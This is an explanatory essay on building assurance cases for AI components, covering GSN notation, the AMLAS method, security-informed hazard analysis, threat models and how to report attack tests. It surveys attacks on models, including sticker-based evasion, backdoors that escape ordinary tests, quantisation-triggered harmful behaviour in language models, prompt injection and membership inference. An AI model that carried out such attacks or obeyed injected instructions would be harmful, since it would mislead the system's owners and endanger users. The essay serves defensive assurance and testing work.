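# Security and Trustworthiness in the Assurance Case for an AI Component

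## What an assurance case is, and what security and trustworthiness mean for an AI component

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use in a stated environment. Mohamad (2023), in *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains*, notes that the avionics and car industries have used such cases for many years. Many of theirs are safety cases, which are meant to show only that a system is safe, whereas a security case is meant to show only that it is secure. The reader is usually a regulator, customer or independent assessor who did not build the system and must decide whether to accept the case.

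An AI component is the part of a larger system made up of a trained model and the code that feeds it inputs and passes on its outputs. Examples include the sign reader in a car and the spam filter in a mail server. An assurance case is harder to write for an AI component because an assessor can often audit ordinary software by reading its code, but a model's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers learned in training. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) warn that organisations may be unable to find flaws hidden in those numbers the way they could find them in open-source code. A developer can easily offer a test score instead, but that covers only a small part of the case.

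### The parts of a case

The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the British Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), calls for an argument that is "reasoned and compelling". *Systems and software engineering* (2022), a joint ISO/IEC/IEEE standard, calls for one that is "convincing and sound". A sound argument has true premises and a conclusion that must follow from them. Read literally, this requirement rules out nearly every case that rests on testing, because ten thousand correct readings don't guarantee that the next one will be correct. The standard later softens the requirement, so that the argument need only establish its claims to specified levels of validity and confidence. This is workable, and it obliges the writer to show the doubts about a claim along with the support for it.

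Four lines are enough to show the parts. Take a camera in a car that reads speed-limit signs (the numbers are invented):

1. The sign reader reads speed-limit signs correctly on British motorways in daylight.
2. That follows if it reads both clean signs and signs with stickers on them correctly, given that nobody has tampered with the camera.
3. It passed a test on 10,000 photographs of clean signs and another on 500 photographs of stickered signs, each against a pass mark that the team had set beforehand.
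4. But the people who placed the stickers had never seen the model, and an attacker who had would place them better.

The claim is that the sign reader identifies signs correctly, and its context is British motorways in daylight. The strategy is to split the claim into one about clean signs and one about stickered signs. The writer states the assumption that nobody has tampered with the camera but does not support it. The two test results are the evidence, and each pass mark is an acceptance criterion. The worry about a better-informed attacker is a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step between them.

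Engineers often draw such arguments in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. In GSN, a claim is called a "goal" and a reference to evidence is called a "solution".

| Label | GSN element | Shape | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | Rectangle | The sign reader reads speed-limit signs correctly |
| C1 | Context | Rounded box | British motorways in daylight |
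| S1 | Strategy | Parallelogram | Argument over clean and stickered signs |
| A1 | Assumption | Oval marked A | Nobody has tampered with the camera |
| G2 | Goal | Rectangle | The sign reader reads clean signs correctly |
| G3 | Goal | Rectangle | The sign reader reads stickered signs correctly |
| Sn1 | Solution | Circle | Results of the test on 10,000 clean signs |
| Sn2 | Solution | Circle | Results of the test on 500 stickered signs |
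| CG1 | Goal, used as a challenge | Rectangle | An attacker who has seen the model can place stickers that fool it |

Arrows with solid heads mean "supported by" and run down from G1 to S1, from S1 to G2 and G3, and from each of those to its test results. Arrows with hollow heads connect G1 to the context and S1 to the assumption. The context also applies to everything below G1, and the assumption to everything below S1. No chain of arrows may loop back, because a claim would then support itself.

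The defeater needs more care because GSN shows it as a dashed arrow, and the writer has to choose what the arrow points at. SCSC warn that people too easily aim a challenge at valid evidence when the fault lies in how the argument uses it. Here, the reader did pass the test on 500 stickered signs, but the step from that result to the claim about stickered signs in general fails, so the dashed arrow belongs on the link between them. The challenge only raises a doubt until somebody produces such an attack. The engineers then draw a cross through the link, and the top claim loses half its support.

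ISO/IEC/IEEE list three places where uncertainty enters an argument, and a reviewer can look for defeaters in each. The first is the inference, as with the stickers. The second is the context, where it may be unclear whether "daylight" includes dusk. The third is the evidence, which would be worthless if the same photographs were also in the training data.

The main alternative to GSN is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which builds the same kind of structure from the three elements it is named after. ISO/IEC/IEEE require no particular notation. SCSC state that drawing an argument in GSN does nothing to make it true.

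### Three things that people call the algorithm

Vassilev and colleagues say they use "ML model" and "algorithm" interchangeably. This does little harm in a taxonomy, but in an assurance case "the algorithm" can mean the training procedure, the trained model or the component around it, so evidence about one can be wrongly used to support a claim about another.

The training procedure is the code that turns data and labels into a model. Some privacy claims depend on it, as do claims about origin, such as who supplied the data, who could have altered it, and whether the downloaded files match the cryptographic fingerprints that their publisher released. Differential privacy, a very strong definition of privacy, bounds how much anyone who sees a procedure's output (here, the model) can learn about any single record that went in. Attacks on the finished model may expose a leak larger than the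 bound allows, but they cannot prove that the bound holds, so the assurance case has to document how the training ran.

A trained model is the set of numbers that training produces, and a test score applies only to that exact set. Developers often store these numbers at lower precision, a step called quantisation, so that the model will run on a phone. Vassilev and colleagues report that an attacker can exploit widely used quantisation methods so that a language model looks benign at full precision but is harmful once quantised. A test report on the original model is then no evidence about the version on the phone.

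The component includes the model and the code around it, such as the step that crops the camera image or a rule that discards any reading of 130 miles an hour. *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says the model is often just one of many parts. It advises designers that ordinary code can restrict what a misbehaving model does to the rest of the system, though it may also limit the model's usefulness. A mediocre model with a strict rule checking its output may be acceptable where an excellent model without one is not, so a claim about how the car behaves needs evidence about the whole component.

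### Performance, robustness, security and trustworthiness

Performance is how well the component does its task on inputs that no attacker has chosen. Robustness is how well it maintains that performance when inputs change, whether by accident (fog, a new lens) or because of an attacker. Security is its ability to resist deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, reveal information or stop working. Trustworthiness is the broadest term. It is the set of properties that justify relying on the component, including reliability, safety, security, privacy, fairness and explainability.

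Vassilev and colleagues draw the lines differently. They describe robustness as the ability to withstand security and privacy attacks, which makes much of security part of robustness. An assurance case has to define its terms at the start, or "robust" will mean able to withstand fog in one claim and an attacker's stickers in the next.

NIST and ISO/IEC share most of their vocabulary for trustworthiness. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) cites NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, an ISO/IEC publication and EU legislation, and summarises what such sources have in common as reliability, safety, transparency, accountability, fairness, robustness and privacy. That summary does not list security by name, but NIST's framework does. Vassilev and colleagues take security, resilience and robustness from the framework as separate concepts, and measure all of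 them by risk, meaning how exposed a system is to some event and how bad the outcome would be. A writer who used the seven shared properties as headings would have no obvious place to discuss the theft of a model.

A high average test score does not imply any of the other three properties, and robustness is the clearest example. Let *A* be the probability that the model correctly labels an input drawn from the test conditions. Let *R* be the probability that it correctly labels every version of that input within some allowed set, such as the sign with up to two stickers. The set includes the unaltered sign, so *R* can never exceed *A*, but it can be much lower. If every sign has some placement of two stickers that makes the model mislabel it, *R* is 0, even if *A* is 0.99. A high average can also hide failures caused by accidental changes. If one test photograph in a hundred shows fog, a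 model that mislabels every foggy sign and labels the rest correctly scores 99%.

Test accuracy is also poor evidence of security. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. An ordinary test set does not contain the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can score as well as a clean one. An assessor also cannot learn from accuracy whether the model reveals its training data.

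Fairness is one part of trustworthiness, and an overall accuracy score can hide a lack of it. Suppose 95% of the people a face recogniser is used on belong to one group and 5% to another, with error rates of 0.5% for the first group and 10.5% for the second. The overall accuracy is again 99%, but the error rate is 21 times as high for the smaller group.

### What attackers do, and when

The March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by whether they violate availability, integrity or privacy. Availability means users get answers in reasonable time. Integrity means the system performs as its owner intended. Privacy covers the training data and the model's own secrets, which traditional security people would call confidentiality. For generative models, which produce text or images, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, in which the attacker gets around the owner's limits on what the model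 will produce.

| Attack | What the attacker does | What it damages | When it strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input so that the model gives a wrong output | Integrity | After deployment |
| Poisoning | Corrupts the training data or the model's own numbers | Integrity or availability | During training, with effects after deployment |
| Backdoor | Plants hidden behaviour, then presents the trigger | Integrity; in generative models also privacy and limits on use | During training, then again after deployment |
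| Theft of data | Questions the model to infer or extract training records | Privacy | After deployment |
| Theft of the model | Questions the model to reconstruct its numbers or design | Privacy | After deployment |
| Direct prompting | Writes prompts that override the owner's instructions | Limits on use; also integrity, privacy and availability | After deployment |
| Indirect prompt injection | Hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read | Integrity, privacy or availability | After deployment |

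Stealing data can take little effort. Training lowers a model's loss, a measure of its error, on the records it learns from. In the simplest attack, the attacker computes the model's loss on one record, such as a patient's file, and concludes that the record was in the training data if the loss is lower than the average over the training records. If the model was trained on the patients of one clinic, being in the training data reveals that the patient attended that clinic.

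Attacks through prompts work because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. When a model is asked to summarise a web page, a sentence in that page can act as a command. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form.

Stealing a model is often a step towards another attack. An attacker who has the model's parameters can work out evasion attacks directly instead of guessing through repeated queries. A leak that looks like a commercial loss may therefore also undermine the evidence for a robustness claim in another branch of the assurance case.

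NIST's taxonomy leaves out conventional attacks on the computers that run the model, such as copying the model file from a badly protected server. These attacks are a matter for ordinary cybersecurity, but the assurance case has to cover them too.

### What a threat model states

An assurance case cannot justify the claim that a component resists every attack. NCSC tells developers that complete security against adversaries will never be possible to assure. Vassilev and colleagues write that widely used learning algorithms lack the security proofs that modern cryptography often relies on, so many defences are used only because they appear to work. A security claim should therefore be limited to the attackers described in the threat model, which sets out their goals, knowledge and resources, and what they can change.

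The attacker's goal is a specific instance of one of the violations in the taxonomy. Researchers also classify attackers by their knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker can at most send queries, and grey-box attackers fall in between. Because white-box attackers know the defences, they can mount an adaptive attack, which is designed to beat a particular defence. Few real attackers know this much, but testers assume they do in order to learn how the system holds up in the worst case.

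An attacker might be able to change the training data, its labels, the model's parameters, the source code, the inputs after deployment, or the documents that a generative model reads as it runs. Some attackers can only send queries.

A threat model should include how much an attacker can spend, although NIST does not classify attacks by spending. Vassilev and colleagues argue that testing before deployment can make an attack take more effort than would-be attackers are willing to make, but that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around measures such as query limits. The writer of an assurance case can apply neither point without stating the attacker's budget.

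In one possible threat model for the sign reader, the attacker wants the car to read 40 as 70 and knows the model completely, having bought a car and taken it apart. The attacker has a week and £500, and can put stickers on signs but cannot touch the training data or the victim's camera. An assessor can test a claim against this threat model. The test on 500 stickered signs was inadequate because the people who made the signs had never seen the model, so they knew less than the real attacker would. Mohamad similarly points out that "acceptably secure" has no fixed meaning until the case defines its target level of security.

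NIST's taxonomy deliberately leaves open how much evidence is enough, and of what kind. Bosch and colleagues interviewed eighteen senior practitioners in the spring of 2026 and grouped their ways of establishing trust in AI-assisted software engineering as operational, engineering, statistical and containment-based. The sample was not meant to be representative. For an AI component, there are five main views on what evidence is needed. Safety engineers argue from hazards, working back from the harm the whole system could do to what the component must get right. Security testers attack the component and report what they could and could not break. Others measure how often it fails and, where they can, prove that it cannot fail on certain inputs. Regulators and auditors check it against the requirements of a law or standard. Some designers prefer to make the system depend less on the component,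 so that a wrong output does little damage.

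## Arguing from the hazards of the whole system

Safety engineers hold that nobody can judge the safety of a component by itself. Suppose a detector misses one stop sign in a hundred. If the car also has a map that marks every stop sign, the misses may do no harm. If the car relies on the camera alone, it will eventually enter a junction without stopping. The detector has the same test score in both cars, so the score is not enough to determine whether the detector is safe. Safety engineers therefore start from the hazards, the states of the whole system that could lead to an accident, and work back to what each component has to get right.

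Arguing from the hazards of the whole system also gives the team a reason for its acceptance criteria. A criterion of 95% for a sign detector is arbitrary if someone chose it because it sounded high, but the team can defend it by showing that a car with that detector would miss no more signs than a careful human driver.

Working back from hazards can lower the required figure as well as raise it. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) tell engineers to account for anything else in the system that could catch an error, including people. A cancer-screening model may have to meet a lower figure if a doctor reviews every result, although doctors who have come to trust a model may review its results less carefully.

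### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York, mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they go into use. Each of its six stages has a template argument in GSN for the team to fill in. The team works through the stages while it develops the model, and returns to an earlier stage if it finds a problem in a later one.

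| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets its share of the system's safety requirements in the stated environment |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements; descriptions of the system and environment | Measurable requirements on the model; results of checking them by expert review or simulation | The model's requirements capture what the component's requirements were meant to secure, and the model meets them |
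| 3. Data | The model's requirements | Data requirements and their justification; three separate data sets; a log of how the team made them; validation results | The data are good enough to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Learning | The model's requirements; development data; internal test data | A chosen model; a log of design decisions; internal test results | The team developed the model in an adequate way |
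| 5. Verification | The chosen model; its requirements; verification data | Test results and, where possible, proofs; a justification of the verification data | The model meets each requirement on inputs that played no part in its development |
| 6. Deployment | The verified model; descriptions of the system, its environment and the target hardware | A log of assumptions; a check of the hardware and software; integration tests and their results | The component still meets its safety requirements inside the real system |

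Each stage also produces a completed argument, and the six arguments join into one case. The scoping claim is at the top, with a development branch and a deployment branch below it. In the development branch, verification results support the claims that the model meets its requirements. The data and learning arguments support those claims indirectly, by giving reasons to trust the data and model that the claims refer to.

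The case depends on the assumption, made during scoping, that the system's engineers gave the component the right safety requirements. Hawkins and colleagues leave the evidence for this to the safety case for the whole system. If the engineers overlooked a hazard or never considered an attacker, the omission will remain even if a team completes all six stages perfectly.

### From a missed stop sign to a pass mark

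Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the method with a hypothetical detector that finds stop signs in video from a car's camera. The hazard is that the car fails to stop where it should, which could cause a collision. They describe four steps from there to a requirement on the detector:

1. Decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, for instance by comparison with a careful and competent driver.
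2. Divide this by the number of stop signs the car will meet in 1,000 miles, which gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign.
3. Work out how many frames the detector must get right for each sign, given the camera's frame rate and the way the car's decision software combines frames.
4. Work out how far away the car must recognise the sign, given its top speed and its worst braking performance on a bad road.

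Paterson and colleagues arrive at three requirements. The detector must report a stop sign in its correct location in 95% of the frames where there is one within 80 metres on the car's path. The probability of reporting a nonexistent stop sign must be below 1% in each frame. The detector must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. They do not show the arithmetic behind these figures, so the example is more useful for illustrating the method than for justifying the numbers.

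The limit on false alarms makes sense only in the context of the whole car. At ten frames a second, a detector just inside the limit would report a phantom stop sign about every ten seconds. This would be intolerable if every report triggered the brakes, but it could be acceptable if the decision software waited until the sign had been detected in several frames. Waiting helps only when the errors are scattered, and an advertising board that looks like a stop sign in one frame will probably look like one in the next. Misses can also persist from frame to frame. If the 95% is an average over all signs, a detector could miss one sign in twenty in every frame where that sign appears and still pass.

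In the requirements stage, the team translates these figures into terms that suit a model. Paterson and colleagues combine all three into one performance requirement, that the detector's mean average precision for stop signs is at least 0.90. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds. The detector attaches a confidence to each report, and accepting less confident reports usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A report counts as correct only if the detector's box overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

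A component can pass on a single number of this kind and still breach the original requirements. A detector that finds 90% of stop signs without any false alarms, but never finds the other 10% at any confidence level, has an average precision of 0.90. It passes, although it falls short of the 95% that the car needs. Paterson and colleagues do require the team to show that the chosen threshold satisfies all three component requirements, and they list the definition of precise metrics among the open questions. It is safer to keep the three requirements as separate acceptance criteria and treat average precision as a summary.

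To meet the robustness requirement, the detector must keep its average precision of 0.90 as conditions vary. Domain experts choose the conditions and their ranges. The example uses four levels each of rain, fog and glare angle, and three each of ambient light, damage to the sign and obstruction of the view. These make 1,728 combinations, and the data requirements call for samples of every viable one.

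### The same detector in the later stages

The data requirements cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. In the example, the detector is for British roads but the photographs come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that British drivers never see. It finds too few photographs of heavy rain and adds synthetic ones. To save training time, the team starts from a model already trained to perceive the road for an autonomous truck. It then trains many candidates and picks the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false alarms.

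Verification has to be independent of development, and the verification data should over-represent hard but realistic cases, such as an obscured sign in fog and poor light. The team also measures how much fog the model can tolerate before it fails to meet its requirement, and compares that level with the fog expected on the road. Paterson and colleagues recommend mathematical proof for some of these limits, but warn that current methods cannot handle many of the networks industry uses.

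Before deployment, the team quantises the model to fit the car's small computer and repeats the verification on that hardware. Monitoring then continues for as long as the component is in use, partly because the first hazard analysis may be incomplete. A team that applied AMLAS to a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer discovered a new hazard after deployment. The system could correctly classify tissue as cancerous but mark too little of it on the map it shows the doctor. The team had to reopen the hazard analysis that the scoping stage is based on.

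Other teams have used AMLAS for a wildfire alert system, a system that advises on treating sepsis, and SMIRK, a pedestrian detector for emergency braking. Their work shows that engineers outside York can follow the method. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating how well the method produces clear safety cases.

None of the detector's requirements mentions an attacker. The robustness tests include half-obscured signs, but an attacker would choose which half to obscure. The four data properties do not cover who could have altered the photographs, and the same question arises for the model taken from the truck. Repeating the tests after quantisation will reveal an accidental loss of accuracy, but probably not a backdoor. A team could add requirements to address these gaps, but under AMLAS it has a reason to do so only if the system's hazard analysis includes malicious causes.

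### Adding attackers to the hazard analysis

The standard British guidance on how to include them is the British Standards Institution's *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2018), a code of practice known as PAS 11281. Its summary is "if it's not secure, it's not safe". According to the code, an attack usually doesn't create a new kind of unsafe state. A car that fails to brake is the same hazard whether the cause is a worn part or an intruder. But the possibility of attack changes how likely a hazard is, so engineers may have to take seriously one they had dismissed as incredible.

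Ordinary safety methods also struggle to estimate the likelihood of an attack. Engineers can use past failures to estimate how often a part wears out, but the frequency of an attack depends on who wants to carry it out and which tools are available at the time. BSI suggest designing a system to withstand attackers up to a stated level of capability, and cite a scale from 1 to 5. An attacker at level 4 can spend several person-weeks on a system and use every publicly available tool. An attacker at level 5, such as a hostile state, can spend several person-years and develop new attacks for the purpose. Against attackers above the chosen level, the designers rely on resilience and incident response. The likelihood estimate needs frequent review, because a newly released tool may let a novice carry out an attack that used to require an expert.

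The practical technique is a version of the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. In an ordinary HAZOP, a team applies a fixed list of guidewords, such as "no action", to each flow of data between the parts of a system. For each one, it asks what would happen, what could cause it, and what would prevent or limit the harm. In a security-informed HAZOP, the team includes security specialists, adds guidewords for security, and counts malicious acts among the possible causes.

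Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, a project known as TIGARS, place this analysis within a seven-step risk assessment:

1. Describe the system, its surroundings and the people with a stake in it, and agree what decisions the assessment will inform.
2. Collect existing analyses, identify possible attackers and their capabilities, and set the criteria for acceptable risk.
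3. Look for conflicts between safety requirements and security policies, resolve them, and record the trade-offs.
4. Go through the system's architecture to identify hazards, their consequences, their causes and the weaknesses an attacker could use.
5. Turn the results into specific attack scenarios, concentrating on those with large consequences.
6. Rank the scenarios by the capability an attacker would need and the harm that would follow.
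7. Review the defences, test how far the conclusions depend on uncertain assumptions, and decide what further controls to add.

The fifth and sixth steps make up for a weakness of HAZOP. It is good at covering every data flow but tends to treat each one separately, and a capable attacker can tamper with several at once.

### What the TIGARS team found

Bloomfield and colleagues carried out the fourth step on a modified Yamaha golf cart, intended as a driverless taxi on private land. They concentrated on the interfaces around its machine-learning components, which detect objects and combine the results with other sensor data. They assumed a sophisticated attacker with expert knowledge of the cart, because anyone can buy a vehicle once it is on sale and practise attacking it.

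They concluded that attacks are a credible threat to the learned components if an attacker can modify their inputs or outputs. One entry in their hazard log covers the flow of images from the camera, under the guideword "no action". The images might stop because the hardware fails or because somebody tampers with the lens. In either case the cart may make an unnecessary emergency stop, which is a hazard if it happens too often. The cart could already compare the camera with its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The team recommended two further automatic checks, to confirm that the camera feed is live and to assess the image quality.

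The entry is useful because it gives one hazard both an accidental and a malicious cause, and the same checks help against both. A check that the feed is live would detect a black image but not stickers on a sign, which leave the picture clear.

In separate laboratory tests, a single brake command made the cart stop completely before it could accelerate again. Stopping in a junction is one of the hazards in the log, and an attacker might need to cause only one false brake command to bring it about. Bloomfield and colleagues proposed that the cart should brake only after several consecutive brake signals. This would filter out isolated errors, but it would also delay braking when the danger is real, and an attacker who can sustain the false signal would still stop the cart.

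The team also found serious weaknesses outside the learned components. An attacker who falsified the data sent to the planner, the ordinary software that sets the cart's target speed, could drive the cart into obstacles that the lidar had already detected. An assurance case that covered only the model would omit this hazard.

The cart was a research vehicle not built to automotive standards, and its developers had done only preliminary work on security. A production car should have stronger defences, so the findings show what the analysis can reveal but don't measure how vulnerable cars on the road are.

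### What kinds of evidence the argument needs

Hazard analysis produces requirements, and the team then has to show that the component meets them. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, observes that safety engineers have described how to structure an assurance case but have not defined in detail what its evidence must achieve. He also observes that machine-learning researchers have produced many measurements but have not shown how these together demonstrate safety. He tries to connect the two bodies of work by tracing how a failure comes about. A cause, such as unrepresentative training data, leaves a weakness in the model. A particular input exposes the weakness, and the model gives a wrong output. If later processing does not correct the output, the system may do something dangerous.

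Burton writes the acceptance criterion, *AC*, as a minimum probability:

*P*(the system keeps its guarantee | the assumptions about its environment hold) ≥ *AC*

For a pedestrian detector, the guarantee might be that it finds each pedestrian within a critical distance often enough, and places them accurately enough, to avoid a collision. He then sorts the evidence into four categories:

- **Direct measurement of the failure rate.** The team runs the system on a sample of inputs that meet the assumptions and counts how often it breaks the guarantee.
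- **Evaluation of the model's weaknesses.** The team tests specific properties, such as whether errors cluster together, which conditions trigger them, and how small a change to the input causes one.
- **Measures during operation.** These include cross-checks against other sensors and warnings that an input is unlike the training data. The evidence is the proportion of dangerous errors that they catch.
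- **Measures during design.** The team may collect better training data, choose a different kind of model or restrict where the system operates. It then repeats the measurements to see whether the change worked.

The categories depend on each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tests show the model misses 1% of pedestrians, and that a comparison with radar catches 90% of missed pedestrians. The system then misses 0.1%, but only if the 90% holds for the pedestrians this model misses, who may also be harder for radar to detect. Burton therefore asks for a separate argument for each kind of error, and notes that some kinds may have no effective check during operation, in which case the design has to deal with them.

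An attacker undermines this calculation in two places. The first is the measured failure rate, which estimates the real one only if the test inputs resemble those the system will meet. Burton concedes that nobody can fully describe the distribution of those inputs for a self-driving car, and an attacker can choose the input. If one arrangement of stickers in 10,000 hides a stop sign, random testing will put the failure rate at about 0.01%, but an attacker who has found that arrangement can use it every time. The second is the radar check, because BSI warn that engineers can't assume two safeguards fail independently when both are open to attack.

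Burton includes deliberately altered inputs when he discusses robustness, so his scheme has a place for attack tests. However, the results of those tests belong with the model's weaknesses, and a team should not average them into the failure rate from ordinary driving.

### Cars that take instructions

The stop-sign detector has one right answer for each image. A newer kind of driving system, built on a vision-language-action model, has a harder task. It takes camera images and instructions in ordinary language, and produces driving actions and an explanation in words. The right response to an instruction depends on the car's surroundings, so the system should not obey "reverse" if someone is standing behind the car.

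*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) offers two argument templates for these systems. The "reject instruction" pattern supports the claim that the car refuses dangerous instructions, and "accept adequate instructions" supports the claim that it carries out suitable ones. Both divide the claim by driving situation, such as being at an intersection, changing lanes or overtaking. To fill in the templates, the team starts with the car industry's usual hazard analysis, which rates each dangerous event by severity, likelihood and how easily someone could control it. The team then adds "safe events", which record what should happen when the car accepts a suitable instruction.

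Including safe events is useful because an ordinary hazard analysis contains only things that go wrong, so a team could miss the need for the second claim. For example, a car that refused every instruction would fully satisfy the first pattern but never transport anyone. AMLAS already balances missed signs against false ones, but it was designed mainly for models that classify or predict, and Paterson and colleagues say that large language models are not their primary concern.

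The rest of AMLAS is still needed alongside the new patterns. Yu and colleagues applied the patterns to SimLingo, a driving model that runs in the CARLA simulator. They list among its functions that it "is able to reject dangerous instructions", but they don't give a rate. Before an assessor could test that claim, a team would have to turn it into a measurable requirement, as York's engineers did for the stop sign, and decide who labels an instruction as dangerous.

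The patterns also cover instructions from a user who may be careless or mistaken. Yu and colleagues do not cover instructions designed to deceive the model, which they leave to future work. An assurance case for a real car would also need claims about deceptive instructions and about indirect prompt injection, for instance from a placard held up in front of the camera.

### Attacks that cause no accident

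The main objection to arguing from hazards is that the analysis starts from accidents, and many attacks cause none. Someone who steals a stop-sign detector harms its owner, but the theft doesn't change how cars that use the detector behave. Someone who extracts a patient's record from a hospital's model harms the patient without changing any diagnosis. A team that considers only physical harm may overlook both attacks.

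Supporters can reply, with some force, that a security-informed analysis considers a wider range of causes. A stolen model makes evasion attacks easier, so its theft may belong in the chain of events that leads to a collision. Bloomfield and colleagues include the confidentiality of design information among the security issues that a safety case should examine. They also assumed from the start that the attacker had expert knowledge of the cart. This is the prudent way to treat theft in a safety argument, because the conclusions still hold if the design leaks.

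But the analysis widens only the range of causes considered. Each entry in the hazard log must still end in a physical hazard, which excludes the leak of a patient's record. BSI exclude privacy and theft from the 2018 code where they do not affect safety, and the revised edition, BSI's *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2026), is still about security risks that could compromise safety. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Impact of security on safety*, part of York's guidance, explains that security assurance in general is not its focus because security often concerns the loss of data or money.

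A team could adapt the method by adding such losses to its list of hazards and working back from them. It would then need new acceptance criteria. The stop-sign requirement started from what a careful driver would miss, but there is no comparable human standard for how many patients' records a model may reveal. The team would have to take that limit from the law, a contract or the people whose data it holds.

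Even for attacks that do cause accidents, the analysis covers only those the team thinks of, and it doesn't show how hard they would be to carry out. The golf cart's hazard log records that someone might tamper with the lens, but the team would have to test the component with attacks to learn how much skill and equipment that takes.

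## Testing the component by attacking it

Security researchers judge a component by attacking it. They hold that a security claim is meaningless unless the attacker is specified, and that the best evidence for the claim is that capable people who knew how the defence worked tried to break it and failed.

Their argument begins with the difference between an input that turns up by chance and one that somebody chose. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a small demonstration, in which a gatekeeper must decide whether a short program may run. The gatekeeper can run the program for a fixed number of steps and permit it if a forbidden operation hasn't occurred by then. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, and among those whose behaviour could be settled, a test of 128 steps missed no unsafe program. Pérez-Acle then wrote a program against each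 of eight gatekeepers, designed to work out what that gatekeeper would decide about it and do the opposite. The gatekeeper that ran programs for their full permitted time was right at all eight time limits. The other seven, including one that ran programs for half the time, were wrong at every limit, and random testing would have given little warning of these failures.

Attack tests can also give only an upper bound on *R*, which the first section defined as the probability that the sign reader correctly labels every allowed version of a sign. If testers find misleading stickers for 30 signs out of 100, the reader withstands attack on at most 70 of them. A better team might find stickers for 60 signs, which would lower that limit to 40, but no further attack can raise it. Only a mathematical proof, known as certified robustness, can give a lower bound on *R*.

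A failed attack is still evidence, but its value depends on who tried. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the component has a weakness the attacker could use. Let *q* be the probability that the testers would find the weakness if it existed. If they find nothing, the probability that it exists becomes

*p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*)

Suppose *p* is 50%. A clean report from a team that would find the weakness nine times in ten lowers the probability to 9%. If the team would find it only one time in ten, the probability falls only to 47%, so an assessor learns almost nothing from the report. Much of the dispute over attack testing is about how large *q* is.

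### From asset to evidence

A security case often starts from assets, the things worth protecting, where a safety case starts from hazards. Mohamad developed a method of this kind, called CASCADE, to fit ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, and evaluated it with security experts at a large car maker. For each asset, the team of engineers asks who might attack it and how, turns the answer into a requirement, and collects evidence that the component meets the requirement. The sign reader's case might include these rows (the figures are invented):

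| Asset | Threat | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speed limit that the car acts on | Someone who has taken a car apart and copied the model puts stickers on a sign so that the car reads 40 as 70 | An attacker with full knowledge, a week and £500 can cause this on at most 2 signs in 100 | Worst result of an outside team's attempt, with at least that budget |
| The model's parameters | A competitor copies them from the car's computer | Copying them takes at least six months of expert work | Report from a laboratory that tried |
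| The training photographs, which show people's faces | Someone questions the model to learn whether a particular photograph was used | The attacker guesses correctly at most 55% of the time, where chance is 50% | Result of the strongest known attack of this type |

The rows on the model's parameters and the training photographs cover the kind of harm that a hazard analysis can miss.

An assessor can check a row by reading it from right to left. The outside team's report supports the requirement only if the team had the knowledge and budget specified in the requirement. The requirement addresses the threat only if a week and £500 is a fair estimate of what the attacker would spend. The table is useful only if it lists the right assets. Mohamad found that earlier methods lacked checks on the quality of the case itself and built such checks into CASCADE. For this table, one check might be a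 separate claim that the list of assets is complete, supported by a review from someone who did not write the list.

Mohamad also found that companies mostly manage security evidence team by team, without a framework for the whole organisation, and that their difficulties are more organisational than technical. One row of the table can involve several teams, so if the testers break the sign reader and their report never reaches the people who maintain the case, the requirement will still appear to be met.

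### What an attack test has to record

An assessor who did not watch the test needs at least five things from the report:

1. The threat model, including what the testers knew, what they could change and what counted as success.
2. The number of attempts and the budget, in queries, hours and money.
3. The strongest attack that the testers tried, and how they adapted it to this particular defence. They should also show that it beats an undefended model, because otherwise its failure may only mean that the attack was bad.
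4. The testers' independence, including who paid them, how much access they had and whether they could report a success freely.
5. The worst result, as well as any average.

An attack's success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, ran a public competition to attack 22 AI agents, which are language models that can act through tools. Entrants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or about 3.3%. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 3.3% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, cites the same competition for a near-perfect success rate. Both figures are fair, but either would be misleading without the number of attempts.

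Averaging results across attacks can also mislead. Suppose one attack makes the sign reader misread 10 signs out of 100 and another makes it misread 15 of the others. The average is 12.5, but an attacker who can try both will make it misread 25. Testers should therefore count a sign as safe only if every attack on it failed.

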